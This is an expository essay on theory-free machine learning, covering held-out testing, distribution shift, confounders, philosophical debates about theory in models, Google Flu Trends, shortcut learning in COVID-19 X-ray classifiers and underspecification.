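# Theory-free machine learning and the detection of its own errors: what models without causal structure cannot know, and what causal modelling can add

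## How a model learns to predict, and how its errors are normally measured

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples so that it can predict something without anyone writing down the rule. A bank can use records of old loans to predict which new applicants will repay, and a hospital can use scans with known diagnoses to predict the diagnosis for a new scan. The idea is older than computers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins its history of the idea with the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693, Halley used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, which are needed to price a life annuity. He calculated these odds from the counts, without any account of why people die.

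Suppose someone wants a program that tells cows from camels, and collects photographs of both. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers) fitted to these photographs may then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach, because labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels worked for nearly every picture in the collection. This example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), but some later papers retell it as a real event. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits the cow and camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The experiment in that 2018 paper used wild animals of the American Southwest, and it is better evidence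 than the thought experiment.

### Features, loss and training

In this example, the input x is a photograph, stored as a grid of pixel values, and the outcome y is "cow" or "camel". A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as the colour of the ground, a hump, or the length of the neck. The model is a function f that takes a photograph and returns a guess, f(x).

Training needs a score for bad guesses, and that score is the loss, ℓ(f(x), y). The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, in which case the average loss is just the error rate. (Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, which also grows with the confidence placed in a wrong answer.) The training procedure goes through the labelled photographs in small batches and adjusts the model's numbers after each batch, so as to bring down the average loss over all n of them:

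$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

Under this formula, two features that lower the average by the same amount are equally good, whether or not they have anything to do with animals.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 450 stand on grass and 50 on sand, while 450 of the camels stand on sand and 50 on grass. A rule that uses only the colour of the ground gets 100 photographs wrong, an error rate of 10%. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape gets 120 wrong, or 12%, because some animals are far away or half hidden by a bush. If training could produce only one of these rules, it would produce the ground-colour rule, which makes fewer errors. A real network will more likely combine the two cues, but training will still favour using ground colour. Background colour is an easy signal, and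 relying on it "barely hurts the loss" (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, 2021).

### The held-out test

A low loss on the training photographs is weak evidence that a model will label new ones correctly. A program that stored every photograph with its label and looked the label up would have a training error of zero, but no basis for judging a new photograph. So developers keep some of the labelled photographs out of training and measure the error on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles in 1959, in a thesis on handwriting recognition, and mailed his data to other researchers.

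The held-out test gives an average over the photographs someone happened to set aside. What the developer wants is the expected error, the average over the whole population from which those photographs came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell\left(f(X), Y\right)\right]$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions under which the measured average error is a fair estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so they can't be used in training. They must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

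The precision of a measured error rate depends on the number of test cases. If the true error rate is 10% and the test has 200 photographs, the measured rate will mostly fall between 6% and 14%. Precision improves with the square root of the number of cases, so halving that range requires four times as many photographs. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* calculates that 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. A guarantee that doesn't rely on the large-sample approximation requires about 15,000. These figures apply to a single model tested once. A developer who tries twenty models on the same photographs can hardly rule out that one of the scores is a fluke. Redesigning a model after seeing its score also lets the test results influence the design.

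People can manage those problems with careful bookkeeping, but the requirement of a single distribution is a different kind of problem. The expected error is an average over only the population that supplied the test photographs. Using it to forecast how the model will perform in use assumes that the cases in use come from that population too, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. This population is usually called the training distribution, because the training and test cases ordinarily both come from it. Hardt and Recht describe the standard as asking the classifier to do "more of the same".

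Developers usually shuffle the data to make the assumption hold for the test. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who assembled MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This allows a clean comparison between models, but it discards information about how the data vary from one writer to the next.

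### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases a model is used on. For example, in a country where half the cows graze on dunes and the camels are as before, the ground-colour rule gets 250 cows and 50 camels wrong out of 1,000 animals, which raises its error rate from 10% to 30%. The shape rule's error rate stays at 12%, provided that animals on dunes are no harder to make out.

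Beery and colleagues measured how much a network's error rate rises when it identifies animals in camera-trap pictures from new locations. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background at each location hardly changes. The researchers chose twenty locations in the American Southwest, trained a network on pictures from ten of them, and tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine locations not used in training. The network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures from the familiar locations and 41.04% of pictures from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56% but made the gap proportionally wider. The species and region were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar enough that the researchers did not think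 it explained the difference.

For the test at familiar locations, the researchers trained on even days and tested on odd days. They chose this split because dividing the data at a single date had made the test harder, as the vegetation and the animals changed with the season. Held-out results from the same cameras could therefore be better or worse depending on how the researchers divided the days between training and testing.

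The error rates are from 2018, so they are not evidence of what current networks achieve, but the same situation still arises. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses camera traps as a test bed because they keep recording new species, activities and imaging conditions. *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 data, along with pictures from the Serengeti, to study how a change of region affects recognition.

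The probability of an input x occurring with an outcome y can be written as a product in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y given x) = P(y) P(x given y). Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors change, and which stay the same, between the training distribution P and the distribution Q of the cases in use. The everyday examples below are from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

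- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change in frequency, but the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same. Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y given x) = P(y given x). Someone trains a model on photographs of cats and dogs and then uses it on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model has had no practice with drawings.
- **Label shift**: the outcomes change in frequency, but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x given y) = P(x given y). A disease becomes more common, and its symptoms are what they always were.
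- **Concept shift**: the chance of an outcome given the same input changes. Q(y given x) ≠ P(y given x). The name people use for a soft drink depends on where in the United States they live, so the right word for the same drink changes with the map.

These three forms of shift are not entirely separate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which quantities change under each form, and under label shift P(y given x) changes as well. The invented photographs show why. With equal numbers of cows and camels, an animal on grass is a cow 90% of the time. Suppose camels now make up nine animals in ten, but 90% of cows and 10% of camels still stand on grass. Of every 1,000 animals, 90 are cows on grass and 90 are camels on grass, so an animal on grass is now a cow only half the time. Some definitions keep concept shift separate by also requiring that the distribution of inputs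 stay the same, Q(x) = P(x), as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) does. It is probably safest to treat each name as a claim about what has stayed fixed, which needs to be justified.

The kind of shift in the cow-on-the-beach example depends on what counts as the input x. If x is the whole photograph, the shift is covariate shift, because beach pictures have become more common but a picture of a cow on a beach still shows a cow. If x is only the colour of the ground, which is all that the ground-colour rule uses, then "cow" has become more likely given "sand", so P(y given x) has changed. A further problem arises if the training collection had no cows on sand. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a change in P(y given x) fail where the old and new inputs do not overlap, because there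 is no old value to compare with the new one.

### Correlation, cause and confounder

Two things correlate when knowing one helps to guess the other, as green ground and cows do in the photographs. One thing causes another when changing the first would change the second. Green ground does not cause an animal to be a cow, because putting grass under a camel would not turn it into one.

Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and pasture to selection bias, because the way people gathered the pictures happened to pair the two. Climate would also produce this correlation. Dry regions have sand and people there keep camels, while wet regions have grass and people there keep cows. Climate would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither causes the other. A prediction based on such a correlation is right as long as the common cause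 keeps working in the same way, but it fails when, for example, someone moves cows to a sandy coast.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes how a lender can break a correlation by acting on it. The lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Income is a plausible confounder because it could affect both choice of shoes and repayment. If the lender starts approving loans based on footwear, applicants will notice and buy Oxfords, but this won't make them any better able to repay.

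The same chapter describes a case its authors encountered. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the comparison. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a held-out test on shuffled samples would have confirmed this. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking. Age is an ordinary confounder here because it affects both the disease and the blood, but the start-up's recruitment had made it separate the two groups almost completely. A doctor could have learned almost nothing from the score about whether a sixty-year-old was ill.

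Correlations can still be useful for prediction. Halley's table, for example, used only correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That expectation must be based on something other than the average loss.

### Three questions about error

People who ask whether a model is reliable may be asking any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

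How often does it err on average? For the ground-colour rule on the original photographs, 10% of the time.

The average error rate is a poor guide to whether the rule will err on a particular photograph. The rule is always wrong about a cow on sand and always right about a cow on grass, so the risk is not 10% for each photograph. The 10% figure is correct as an average, but it would badly mislead a farmer on the coast who took it as the risk for his own herd.

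A person can check a model's label for a photograph of a cow by looking at the photograph, but nobody can check whether a loan will be repaid before it falls due, and nobody looks at most pictures when camera traps produce millions of them. In such cases, a user trying to spot a wrong prediction before the true outcome is known has only what the model outputs along with its answer. Beery and colleagues tried a commercial image tagger, Clarifai, on a few photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", each at 0.97 or higher, and nothing in the output would make a user suspect that "cow" was missing. A few photographs are only anecdotal evidence. Calibration would not show whether a particular prediction is wrong either, because it measures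 the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over many cases.

The held-out test measures only the model's average error, and the measurement is valid only while the model is used on cases from the same distribution as the test cases.

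## What "theory-free" means and whether any model is

A network fitted to photographs of cows and camels contains no explicit knowledge of why either animal lives where it does. People often call such models theory-free. Some mean it as praise, because a model with no theory can't inherit a wrong one. Others argue that every model contains some theory.

### From two cultures to the end of theory

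In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman made an influential case for doing without assumed mechanisms. He described nature as a black box that takes in inputs x and produces an outcome y. Members of what he called the data modelling culture assume what is inside the box, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and then estimate the weights. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y from x. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

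Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from an assumed model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's. Standard tests of fit gave little protection. When he simulated seven-dimensional data that did not follow a straight-line relationship, they accepted the straight-line model until the departure was extreme. Instead, he wanted statisticians to judge models by how well they predict held-out cases. The one assumption in the theory behind this approach was that the data are drawn independently from a single distribution, which the held-out test also requires.

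Breiman still thought explanation mattered. He advised aiming for accuracy first, "then try to understand why", and Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, reads Breiman's paper as a plea for more emphasis on prediction. One of Breiman's own successes relied on chemistry. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Breiman looked up the marks that chlorine leaves in the spectra, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and used a decision-tree algorithm to select among them. The resulting tree was right 95% of the time.

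Breiman also found that different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. He trained a small neural network 100 times on one simple dataset, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Such solutions could disagree badly under new conditions, and their test scores would not show which one to trust.

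Seven years later, Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He pointed out that Google ranked web pages by counting links, without knowing why one page was better than another, and proposed that science do the same. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and "we can stop looking for models." His main scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and discovered thousands of species about which he knew almost nothing else. The example is odd, because it takes a fair amount of genetics to count an unfamiliar sequence as a new species. Three days later, *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay "a new low point" for the magazine.

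Anderson claims that, with enough data, correlation makes explanation unnecessary. This is much stronger than the claim that a model can predict well without explaining anything, which Halley's life table had already shown. The weak point is "enough data", since another million photographs of cows on pasture would provide very little information about cows on beaches.

Versions of the claim persist. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard method as looking for patterns without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know about the system. Andrews also discusses philosophers who accept this description but disagree about what follows. Srećković, Berber and Filipović expect prediction without explanation to change how people do science, while Boon concludes that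 machine learning can't replace science. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe Wolfgang Pietsch's more careful version, in which researchers need theory to frame a question and choose relevant variables, but the learning method itself involves no hypotheses about causal connections.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, a few months after Anderson's essay, Google launched a service that estimated flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already collected doctors' reports of flu-like illness, but these took one to two weeks to appear, while search data were available almost at once.

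Ginsberg and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, describe the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries and checked how closely the weekly frequency of each one tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. They then pooled the 45 queries that together gave the best fit. The resulting model had a single input, the share Q of searches in a region that used one of those queries, and it estimated the share I of visits to doctors that were for flu-like illness:

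$$\operatorname{logit}(I) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two β's are numbers fitted to past data, and ε is the remaining error. On 2007–08 data that the team had kept out of the fitting, the model's estimates correlated very closely with the CDC's figures, with an average correlation of 0.97.

Google Flu Trends then missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring rather than winter, and Google revised the set of queries. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer and colleagues (2014) found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following winter they were more than double the CDC's.

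People found the error by comparing the estimates with the CDC's reports, and it became widely known when *Nature* reported on it in February 2013. The same comparison could have revealed the error much earlier. Lazer and colleagues showed that one week's error helped to predict the next week's, and that projecting slightly old CDC figures forward gave better estimates than the search model. Combining the two sources worked better still. All of these checks relied on doctors continuing to count patients.

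The cause is less certain. Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which could have prompted healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues replied that this would not explain the large overestimates of the year before. They suspected changes to the search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Either cause would be concept shift, because the same volume of searches would now indicate less flu.

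They also suspected that the original fit was partly accidental. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the flu season for reasons unrelated to flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had themselves found searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, among their top 100. Such a query is a shortcut, and it would fail to track a spring epidemic. Outsiders could not determine how much each explanation contributed, because Google never published the full list of queries.

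Google Flu Trends is good evidence against the claim that enough data makes explanation unnecessary. Google had an enormous number of searches, and more of them would not have fixed the errors that arose when the relationship between searches and illness changed. The case is weaker evidence against prediction from correlations in general, because the model was simple and the correction that worked best added a different kind of data, from the CDC, and no theory of why people search.

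### Four things that people call theory

Arguments about whether a model is theory-free often go wrong because "theory" can mean several things.

A scientific theory is a general explanation that also covers cases nobody has observed. Immunology explains why people who recover from an infection often don't catch it again, and that explanation applies to new outbreaks as well as old ones.

A causal model can be much narrower. It describes which variables cause which, in enough detail to compute the effects of actions. For the flu searches, it might include an arrow from illness to searching and another from news coverage to searching. It would contain no virology, but anyone who wrote it down would have known that searches could rise without more flu.

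Every learning algorithm also has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The flu model could only represent a straight-line relationship between the two logits. A convolutional network, a common type of image model, applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it can detect an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appears. These preferences are unavoidable. Suppose a model has to label four new photographs as cow or camel. If all 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of true labels are equally likely whatever the training photographs showed, every rule will get two labels right on average. The "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert in 1996, generalise this. No algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible learning environments, so an algorithm can do better only where its preferences suit the problem.

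Finally, people choose what to collect, what to predict and which errors to penalise. Leaving out the basketball searches was a choice like this.

Google Flu Trends had built-in preferences and relied on human choices, but it had no theory of epidemics or causal model of searching. Showing that every model needs such preferences and choices does not show that every model needs a theory or causal model of its subject.

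### Does machine learning depend on theory?

Andrews argues that machine learning needs theory, which she broadly takes to include any knowledge or prior conception of the subject. Machine learning is a form of induction, because it extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. Since the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, philosophers have generally accepted that observations alone can't justify this step and that people must bring some assumptions to it. Andrews calls the aim of removing theory the theory-free ideal, and thinks it does harm because scientists who believe they have made no assumptions don't check the ones they have made.

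Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists knew that when two distant positions in a sequence tend to vary together, they may be touching in the folded protein. The designers therefore gave the network related sequences from other proteins along with the one it had to fold. They also gave it known structures of similar proteins and wrote a loss function that penalised parts facing the wrong way and bonds with the wrong geometry.

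The example of failure comes from single-cell transcriptomics, which measures how active thousands of genes are in each of many cells. Researchers commonly use one algorithm to reduce these measurements to tens of dimensions, and then another, t-SNE or UMAP, to produce a two-dimensional map. They read clusters on the map as groups of similar cells. Supporters recommend the method as driven by data and free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 by giving UMAP data with a known shape. The shape was unrecognisable in the map, which also showed groups that did not exist.

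These examples support Andrews's practical advice better than the general claim. AlphaFold shows that theory can help a great deal, but Andrews gives no comparison with a similar network trained without the biology. In the transcriptomics case, the missing knowledge was largely mathematical, since someone who knew nothing about cells could have worried about reducing so many dimensions to two.

Assessing this objection requires distinguishing between two kinds of expert knowledge. Termine and colleagues reserve "theory" for knowledge of the field where scientists apply the model, such as immunology, and exclude knowledge of statistics or engineering. Their paper came out before Andrews's and responds to similar arguments by Hansen and Quinon, who hold that building and using models takes expert knowledge at every stage.

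They compare machine learning with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed by recovery or death (R):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{S}{N}I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{S}{N}I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here β sets how fast infection spreads and γ sets how fast infected people recover or die. No term moves anyone from R back to S, because the modellers assume, based on immunology, that recovered people are immune. Writing these equations requires some knowledge of disease, and data serve mainly to estimate β and γ.

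By contrast, an engineer can use the same loss function to relate age to cancer risk or financial risk to income, and the same type of network to tell cats from dogs or moles from melanomas. Termine and colleagues call such steps theory-indifferent. These steps do not require knowledge of the field, though it can help, as it did for AlphaFold. Termine and colleagues add that deep learning has made more of the process theory-indifferent. Researchers who used brain scans to detect psychiatric disorders once had to choose features such as the thickness of the cortex, but a convolutional network learns its own features from the pixels.

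Theory still enters a model through its data. Biologists organise their databases using biological concepts, and a model trained on those databases absorbs some of that knowledge, which Termine and colleagues call theory-infection. Scientists also use theory to interpret what a finished model has learned. Their example is a 2011 classifier that separated cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones. Its developers compared the results with a standard catalogue of gene functions and found that the mutations in the cancer-causing group were associated with processes such as growth, which experiments had already linked to cancer. This comparison helped biologists interpret the model, but Termine and colleagues are clear that it does not show the model is reliable.

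Most of the disagreement between the two papers is about how much the word "theory" covers. The narrower meaning is more useful for finding errors. A preference for straight lines is an assumption, but it contains no claim about flu that a doctor could check. Knowledge absorbed from a database is almost as hard to check, because it affects the predictions without being stated anywhere.

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* that a model can start without a theory and become one. They regard models that represent, generalise and explain as low-level theories, and argue that scientists routinely infer such models from data. One of their examples is a network that predicts lung cancer from scans of small growths called nodules. It could still tell malignant nodules from benign ones when the two groups were matched for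 size, so size mattered less than doctors had assumed. They admit that it is unclear which other features the network used, and claim only a minimal kind of explanation for it. Another model, which used smoking history and reported symptoms, identified chest pain as an important sign of lung cancer.

Neither model clearly explains the disease. The second model would estimate a lower risk for a patient without chest pain, but giving a patient a painkiller would not lower the risk of cancer. Their strongest example is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Researchers used an algorithm to learn causal links between altered genes and gene activity in tumours, and divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms. This is much closer to a theory, and it came from data. But inferring causes from data in this way requires further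 assumptions. One is that, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect.

### Intellectual debt and the case for theory

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people rely on answers they can't explain. His model is drug discovery, where aspirin, for example, dates from 1897 but went unexplained until 1995. Machine learning extends this practice to many more fields, and Zittrain worries that the debts will interact as one unexplained system takes in the output of another. His most relevant point is that having a theory lets people notice when it stops working, and that without one they may not realise anything has changed.

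Continued measurement can substitute for theory as long as true outcomes keep arriving soon enough to act on, and this is the best objection to Zittrain's argument. People took aspirin for nearly a century without an explanation of how it worked, and patients rely mostly on trials and reports of side effects to protect them from bad drugs. Likewise, the CDC's counts exposed the flu model's errors without any theory of searching. Zittrain accepts that the debt is often worth taking on, and asks mainly that people keep track of it. His argument is strongest where outcomes arrive late or never, or where people stop collecting them because the model seems to have made them unnecessary.

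In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg draw a broader contrast between AI's prediction from data and human causal reasoning, which starts from theory. They argue that if beliefs should always match the available evidence, nobody would have reason to pursue an idea that the evidence is against. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, nine weeks after a rival's public failure. Felin and Holweg argue that a theory lets people go beyond existing data by guiding them to experiments that produce new data. Judea Pearl similarly criticises model-free learning on the grounds that correlations alone cannot answer questions about the effects of actions.

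The example is flawed because the sceptics had theories too. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, whom Felin and Holweg also cite, wrongly argued from physics that flight was impossible. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked the case opportunistically, and a fair test would include the many people who held on to a theory against the evidence and failed. The Wrights also had a way to try things out, which LeConte's table of birds lacked, so their success supports experiment at least as much as theory. Felin and Holweg also concede in a footnote that supposedly theory-free systems contain their designers' "mini-theories" about what matters, which weakens the contrast with human thinking.

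### The sense used from here on

From here on, a theory-free model is one built from data without stated knowledge of how the outcome comes about. No model is free of all assumptions, so the term would be useless if it meant that. A theory-free model's design may strongly favour some patterns over others, and its makers may have chosen the data with great care. The cow and camel network and Google Flu Trends are theory-free in this sense, but the SIR model is not. AlphaFold and Breiman's chlorine tree fall in between, because their designers built in some knowledge of the subject and relied on data for the rest.

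People can check a model's stated assumptions separately from its forecasts. The SIR model includes the claim that recovered people stay immune. If doctors begin to see second infections, an epidemiologist can tell which part of the model has failed and expect its forecasts to go wrong, before comparing them with the final count. Someone still has to look for second infections, and the claim may have been wrong from the start. The flu search model had no similar claim to check. Its formula would have been the same whether people were searching because they were ill or because they had seen the news.

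## How models come to rely on correlations that fail elsewhere

Google Flu Trends did well on held-out data and then failed in use. Much larger models fail in the same way. These failures have several causes, and a fix for one often does nothing for another.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not under the conditions that matter, like the green ground in the cow photographs. Training rewards any predictive feature, especially one that is easy to learn. Suppose a network outputs a probability p that a patient has a disease, and the label y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. With the usual loss, each example pushes the network's score up or down in proportion to y − p. At the start, p is around 0.5, so a sick patient's scan pushes with a strength of 0.5. If the network quickly learns an easy feature that raises p to 0.99, the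 push drops to 0.01, leaving little pressure to learn a harder feature, such as the faint signs of the disease itself.

In 2020, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, two medical students who were also doing doctorates in computer science at the University of Washington, doubted these results. According to their department, the Allen School (2021), they thought it likely that the networks had learned to recognise where an image came from, because images of the new disease were scarce.

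DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset like those used for the published models. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single US hospital. Those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The researchers trained a standard convolutional network on these images and measured its AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

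DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as the training images. The AUC fell to 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, a loss of about half the network's advantage over guessing. They then trained on the Spanish images, expecting better results because the sick and healthy patients at least came from the same region, but the AUC was 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The held-out tests did not reveal the problem because the held-out images had the same signs of their source as the training images.

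To find those signs, the team used saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image corners. The team then swapped the side-marking letters between a sick patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's. In the pair shown in the paper, the healthy patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

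The swaps are better evidence than the saliency maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in a training set, so that it became a shortcut. In a second training set, they put it on half of each, which made it useless for telling the animals apart, and in a third they left it out. Five methods for making saliency maps highlighted the watermark in test images whichever set the network had trained on. A bright letter in a saliency map may therefore mean only that the letter has sharp edges. The maps may not help much with individual errors either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), adding a saliency measure to two simpler warning signs made it slightly harder to pick out a network's false alarms in one outside collection (the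 AUC fell from 0.669 to 0.646).

The watermark experiment also shows that a held-out test can give the worse model a higher score. On test images with the 80/20 watermark, the network trained on such images had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the network trained on evenly watermarked images. A developer with only those test images would choose the first network. When the watermark was no longer informative, the first network's AUC fell to 0.79, while the second's stayed at 0.89.

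Testing at another hospital is a stronger check, but it can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, about as well at new hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They also checked whether the task had changed, since doctors may publish the most striking cases, while the Spanish hospitals relied on laboratory tests. The performance gap remained when they counted only those Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

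The damage was probably small. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used these models to treat patients, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals.

### How the data were collected

A network can only use a shortcut if the data contain one, and people often create shortcuts when they put a dataset together. The COVID-19 X-rays are an extreme case, because an image's label could always be predicted from its source. More images from the same two sources would not have helped. Training the network to ignore the source would not have helped either, because this would also have removed everything that separated the sick from the healthy.

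Milder versions of this problem are harder to notice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on pooled X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was scored separately.

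The pooled score can be higher than both because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Suppose 40 of 100 patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 2 of 100 at another. A rule that ignores the X-rays and ranks everyone at the first hospital above everyone at the second has an AUC of 0.79. On the researchers' own pooled data, this rule reached 0.861. A network that could recognise the hospital could therefore reach 0.861, compared with the pooled score of 0.931, without using any information about the lungs. Testing on held-out images didn't reveal this because they contained the same mix of hospitals. The researchers found it by scoring each hospital separately and testing at a third, in Indiana, where the AUC was 0.815. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, within the uncertainty, so performance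 doesn't always drop much at a new hospital.

The hospital is a confounder in this example, since it affects both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Doctors' decisions can also affect the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use the ink. But the network was meant to help doctors decide whether a lesion was cancerous, before they had drawn any ink.

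Collecting data more carefully seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to detect particular shortcuts, such as image sharpness and contrast. It reports that these two properties predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network with an AUC of 0.82 on later images from its home hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. The home score is much lower than 0.99, but a doctor elsewhere could have relied on it.

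### Underspecification

The skin-cancer data favoured the wrong feature, but in other cases the data do not favour any one solution. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the held-out test. Breiman's 32 different neural networks for the same small dataset were an early example.

The SIR model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation for the number of infected people simplifies to

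$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma) I, \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

The early case counts determine only the difference β − γ. Rates of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 per day give the same early curve as β = 0.25 and γ = 0.05, because both differences are 0.2. But at the peak, about 9% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of rates, and about 48% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value, and some forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

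So a model with a stated theory can be underspecified too, but the theory lets an epidemiologist see what is missing. Here γ is one divided by the average time people stay infectious, which doctors can measure in patients. An image network has millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody knows which measurement would determine their values.

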